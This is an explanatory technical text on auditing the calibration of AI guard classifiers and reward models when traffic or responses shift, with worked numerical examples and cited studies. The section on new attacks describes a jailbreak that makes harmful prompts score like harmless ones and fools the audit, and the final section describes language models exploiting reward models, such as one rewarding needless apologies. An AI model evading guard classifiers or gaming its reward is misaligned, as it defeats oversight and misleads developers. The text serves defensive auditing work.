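Suppose a guard model outputs only three probabilities and is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark in which half of the prompts are harmful. It gives 0.9 to 72% of the harmful prompts and 8% of the harmless ones, 0.5 to 20% of each, and 0.1 to the rest. Live traffic differs from the benchmark by label shift, which means that the share of harmful prompts changes, here to 2%, but the distribution of prompts within each class stays the same.

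As with LLaDA-Guard, Bayes' rule gives the new frequency of harm at each score. If the share of harmful prompts changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, a calibrated probability $p$ has to become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

The last factor here is 1/49, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 49.

| Guard's probability | Share of benchmark | Share of traffic | Actually harmful in traffic |
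|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 70.7% | 0.2% |

The guard's ECE rises from zero to 23%. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), correcting for label shift restored almost perfect calibration, and class frequencies estimated from unlabelled data worked nearly as well as the true ones.

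### Estimating the new share from unlabelled scores

One way to estimate the share of harmful prompts is to treat the guard as an unreliable rater whose error rates are known from the old labels. The guard gives 0.9 to 9.28% of the traffic, so the estimated share is

$$\frac{0.0928-0.08}{0.72-0.08}=2\%.$$

This works even if the guard is miscalibrated, but, as with raters, small errors in the rates matter most when harm is rare. If the share of harmless prompts scoring 0.9 in live traffic were 9% instead of 8%, the estimate would be 3.5%.

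Expectation-maximisation uses the probabilities themselves. It starts with the benchmark's share of 50% and averages the guard's outputs over the traffic, which gives 25%. It then corrects every output for a share of 25% and averages again, which gives 15%. It repeats these two steps until the estimate settles at 2%.

This method needs a guard that is calibrated on the old data. In a two-class example, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that the error of the estimate is proportional to both the calibration error and the size of the shift. Suppose another guard correctly classifies 80% of both harmful and harmless benchmark prompts, but always states 90% confidence. When the true share of harmful prompts is 2%, expectation-maximisation would estimate it at 14%. The auditor should therefore recalibrate the guard on the old labels first. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation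 under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate class frequencies in a stream of new data.

### Calibration error under label shift

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, turn these frequencies into an estimate of calibration error. For each bin $b$ of scores, the estimated frequency of harm in the new data is

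$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\times\frac{\text{share of old prompts that are harmful and in } b}{\text{share of new prompts in } b}.$$

For the 0.9 bin this is $0.04\times0.36/0.0928=15.5\%$, as in the table. The auditor then compares each bin's frequency with the guard's average output in that bin.

They tested the method on product reviews (Amazon) and wildlife photographs (iWildCam), using an error measure based on squared gaps and multiplied by 100:

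| Model and dataset | Error on old data | True error on new data | Estimate without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Amazon | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| BERT, Amazon | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large, iWildCam | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

For the reviews, the estimates were much more accurate than assuming the old error still applied. For ViT-Large, the estimate was 0.30 too high and the old error was 0.33 too low, so the method helped very little. The researchers created the shift by discarding items from the more common classes, so these tests show how the method performs when its assumption holds.

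*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), the same group's successor, chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error on the new data. On the reviews, it reduced the average error (now summed over the five star ratings) from 19.2 to 3.4, compared with 6.1 for a temperature fitted to the old labels. On the wildlife photographs, it reduced the error only from 19.4 to 14.7.

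Its largest advantage was on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, where its error was 5.9 and the next best method's was 25.1. That result may be misleading because the new data contained every class equally often. A very high temperature would give each class a probability near 1%, producing a low calibration error but almost useless probabilities. Popordanoska and colleagues note that their temperature for this dataset was considerably higher than those of related methods, and suspect that the optimisation process was the cause. An auditor can avoid this problem by also checking log loss, calculated on the old labels reweighted by class.

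The binary test closest to a safety audit used tumour images. The estimates stayed close to the truth as the share of tumours rose from 17% to 80%, but they needed about 4,000 samples to be accurate and tended to be too high with fewer. A safety classifier usually faces the opposite change, from a benchmark with many harmful prompts to traffic with very few. If 2% of prompts were harmful, a sample of 4,000 would include only about 80 harmful ones.

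### New attacks

Label shift is a plausible assumption when a developer moves a guard to a product with fewer malicious users. It fails when attackers change their methods, because this changes what harmful prompts look like. Suppose 10% of the traffic is harmful, but four fifths of the harmful prompts use a new jailbreak and the guard scores them exactly as it scores harmless ones. The distribution of scores is then identical to the one in the first table. Both methods estimate that 2% of the traffic is harmful, so the auditor lowers the guard's score of 0.1 to 0.2%. But 8.4% of the prompts with that score are harmful, so the original score was nearly right and the corrected one is about 37 times too low.

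Unlabelled scores can expose some violations of the assumption. In the example, the guard gives 0.5 to 20% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, so any mixture of the two must also score 0.5 on 20% of prompts. If 30% of the traffic scored 0.5, something other than the class frequencies would have changed, but this test does not detect the disguised jailbreak.

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for any one of three tasks under dataset shift (calibrating a classifier, estimating class frequencies and predicting accuracy) would also solve the other two. Estimating class frequencies or accuracy instead of calibration therefore doesn't help.

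### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, is plausible under a fixed written policy because the same text should get the same verdict this year as last year.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the guard stayed calibrated because all prompts with the same score were equally likely to be harmful, which is usually not the case. Suppose 90% of the old prompts scored 0.8 are direct requests and 10% are stories. If 85% of the direct requests and 35% of the stories are harmful, then 80% of these prompts are harmful overall, so the guard is calibrated at this score. But if half of the new prompts with this score are stories, only 60% are harmful. The guard becomes miscalibrated because it doesn't discriminate between the two kinds of prompt and their proportions have changed.

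Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each old label in proportion to how much more common that kind of prompt has become. Direct requests get a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and stories a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. Among 200 old labels, the weighted frequency of harm is then

$$\frac{180\times0.56\times0.85+20\times5\times0.35}{200}=0.60.$$

Real prompts don't fall into two clear groups, so auditors train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, each prompt's weight is the classifier's odds that the prompt is new. A prompt with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

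Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the example, half of the result depends on 20 labels, and the 200 weighted labels are about as informative as 72 unweighted ones. If the old data contain no stories, weighting cannot correct for their absence. The direct requests alone account for 42.5 harmful prompts in every 100, and the stories could add anything from 0 to 50, so the frequency could be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%. The auditor can still detect the problem by training a classifier to tell old data from new, because it will classify the stories as new with near certainty.

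This limits the method for new jailbreaks. The policy gives them definite labels, but the old data contain nothing similar to learn those labels from. The auditor could describe prompts more coarsely, such as by topic, so that the old and new data overlap. But that makes the assumption doubtful, because a chemistry question from an attacker is more likely to be harmful than one from a student.

A classifier calibrated on one dataset can be poorly calibrated on another, even when the inputs are similar. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier calibrated on postal digits and house numbers had an ECE of 1.5% on those images but 16.2% on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits.

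A correction that rests on the wrong assumption can also be worse than ignoring the new data. Popordanoska and colleagues tested TransCal, a method designed for covariate shift, under label shift. Its average error on the reviews was 10.3, compared with 6.1 for a temperature fitted to the old labels alone. On the wildlife photographs, though, TransCal did slightly better than LaSCal. When both the class frequencies and the inputs changed, LaSCal still beat the temperature fitted to the old labels for all the models tested. Its correction can therefore help when its assumption is only partly true, but this is not guaranteed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies sets of plausible labels rather than probabilities, concludes that an unrestricted shift requires labels from the new data.

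### When only violations are recorded

Many companies record confirmed violations but never confirm that a prompt is harmless. The auditor then has positive and unlabelled data. Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama (2026), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to estimate ECE from them. In each bin, the calibration gap multiplied by the bin's share of traffic is

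$$\pi\times(\text{share of violations in } b)-(\text{share of traffic in } b)\times(\text{average prediction in } b).$$

This formula uses no harmless labels. In the 2% example, 72% of violations score 0.9, so the result for that bin is $0.02\times0.72-0.0928\times0.9=-0.069$. The other bins give −0.096 and −0.069, and the absolute values add up to the correct ECE of 23%. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, with the best bin size, their estimate converges as fast as one from fully labelled data, and it performed comparably in their experiments.

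The auditor still needs $\pi$, the overall share of harmful prompts. An error in $\pi$ changes the estimated ECE by at most the same amount, but even a small error matters when violations are rare. If the auditor uses 4% when the true share is 2%, the estimated frequency doubles in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated guard appears to understate the risk by half.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) estimates $\pi$ from a group of high-scoring items that are nearly all positive. If 10% of confirmed violations and 0.2% of the traffic score above some threshold, and all of that traffic is harmful, then $\pi=0.002/0.10=2\%$. If only half of it were harmful, this estimate would be twice the true share. The 0.9 group in the example is only 15.5% harmful, so using it would give $\pi=12.9\%$. A group that is nearly all harmful is hard to find when harm is rare.

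The confirmed violations must also be a random sample of all violations, but a guard often determines which ones moderators see. Suppose moderators review only prompts that score 0.9. Every confirmed violation then falls in that bin, and the formula gives its frequency of harm as $0.02/0.0928=22\%$ instead of 15.5%. The formula gives zero for the other bins, although they contain 28% of the harmful prompts, so the estimate leaves out the violations that the guard misses. User reports don't depend on the guard's score, but people may report some kinds of harm more often than others.

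Removing the confirmed violations from the traffic causes a smaller error. If 200 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and moderators remove 100 of them, the share of harmful prompts falls from 2% to about 1%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) corrects this error by putting the removed violations back.

Harmless prompts may change less than attacks do. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) show that a classifier can learn from unrepresentative positive examples if the negative class stays the same and unlabelled data are available from both the old and the new setting. The same idea would correct the audit of the disguised jailbreak if the auditor knew that 10% of the traffic was harmful. In the old labelled data, 72% of harmless prompts score 0.1, so harmless prompts in that bin make up $0.9\times72\%=64.8\%$ of the traffic. The bin contains 70.7%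 of the traffic, so the remaining 5.9 points must be harmful, which gives the correct harmful frequency of 8.4% for the bin. But the auditor would need a random sample of labels, or some other outside source, to learn that 10% of the traffic is harmful.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, extend this approach to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. Their method also handles two unlabelled sources with known but different shares of positive cases. Suppose that 40% of prompts from suspended accounts are harmful, compared with 2% of general traffic, and that the guard gives 0.9 to 33.6% and 9.28% of them respectively. If harmful prompts look alike in both sources, and so do harmless ones, the share of harmful prompts scoring 0.9 must be

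$$\frac{0.98\times0.336-0.60\times0.0928}{0.40-0.02}=72\%.$$

No individual prompt needs a label, but the two shares have to come from somewhere.

With ten bins, testing 100 subgroups instead of one increases the leading term of the error bound by only about 60%. However, this measure multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the data, so a gap of 50 points in a language that makes up 1% of the traffic counts as only 0.5 points. An auditor concerned about that language should divide the weighted gap by the language's share, though this also magnifies the sampling error.

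For a reward model, selective records are harder to use. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats a pair as positive when a human agrees with an LLM judge's preference. Its method reverses the judge's verdict on unreviewed pairs that don't resemble the verified ones, but doesn't estimate ECE. If an auditor applied the ECE formula to such data, $\pi$ would be the judge's overall rate of agreement with humans, which is one of the main things the audit is meant to measure.

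### Training against a reward model

With pairs of responses, the responses themselves change, because developers use the reward model to choose responses with high scores or to train for them. Label shift explains little here, because randomising the order of each pair fixes the class frequencies at one half.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can break calibration. Suppose an outcome reward model gives 0.95 to every answer on easy problems, and all of those answers are correct. On an equal number of hard problems, every answer is wrong, but the model gives 0.95 to 5% of the answers. If the developer samples one answer per problem, about 95% of the answers scored 0.95 are correct. If the developer samples sixteen and keeps the highest-scoring one, the selected answer scores 0.95 on 56% of the hard problems as well as on all the easy ones, so only 64% of the selected answers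 with that score are correct.

Training the language model can make overrated responses even more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which the language model then exploited. Suppose such a reward model gives a 0.9 probability of winning to every response in a group. In this group, 95% are ordinary responses, which win 93% of the time, and 5% contain needless apologies and win 33% of the time. The group therefore wins 90% of the time, and the reward model is calibrated on it. If training raises the share with apologies to 60%, the group wins only 57% of the time.

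This is covariate shift. Unusually, the auditor can calculate the importance weights directly, because both versions of the language model give the probability of any response. A response's weight is its probability after training divided by its probability before. But the weights quickly become too large to work with. If the trained model's KL divergence from the original is 10 nats, its responses are typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as they were before training, so a set of old labelled responses would contain almost none like them.

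Researchers have documented the resulting overestimation mainly through average scores. Lambert describes how a reward model's score can keep rising during training while quality, as judged by people or held-out tests, eventually falls. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, in which the scores of the reward model used for training diverged from those of a held-out reward model as the language model moved further from its starting point. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that the evaluation of a visual reward model for robots hid errors on the cases that optimisation made more common. These results are good reasons to distrust the old calibration, but they don't measure how far Bradley-Terry probabilities drift from observed preferences.

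A direct measurement on a different kind of reward is more reassuring. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using an LLM judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 answers sampled in each run against an answer key. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 7.4% on these answers, compared with 14.1% for a judge that used the same model's ordinary softmax probabilities. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat during training, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy.

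Calibration can therefore survive training, at least for one small language model on questions with checkable answers. But an average gap that stays flat could still hide errors that cancel. If training raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 60%, label shift alone would mean that answers with a previously calibrated score of 0.5 were now correct about 78% of the time, and these underestimates could offset overestimates elsewhere. A Bradley-Terry model trained on human preferences also gives the language model more to exploit, because people can prefer a fluent or flattering answer that an answer key would mark wrong. To check whether the Bradley-Terry model is still calibrated, the auditor needs new comparisons of responses from the current language model and has to repeat the test as training continues.
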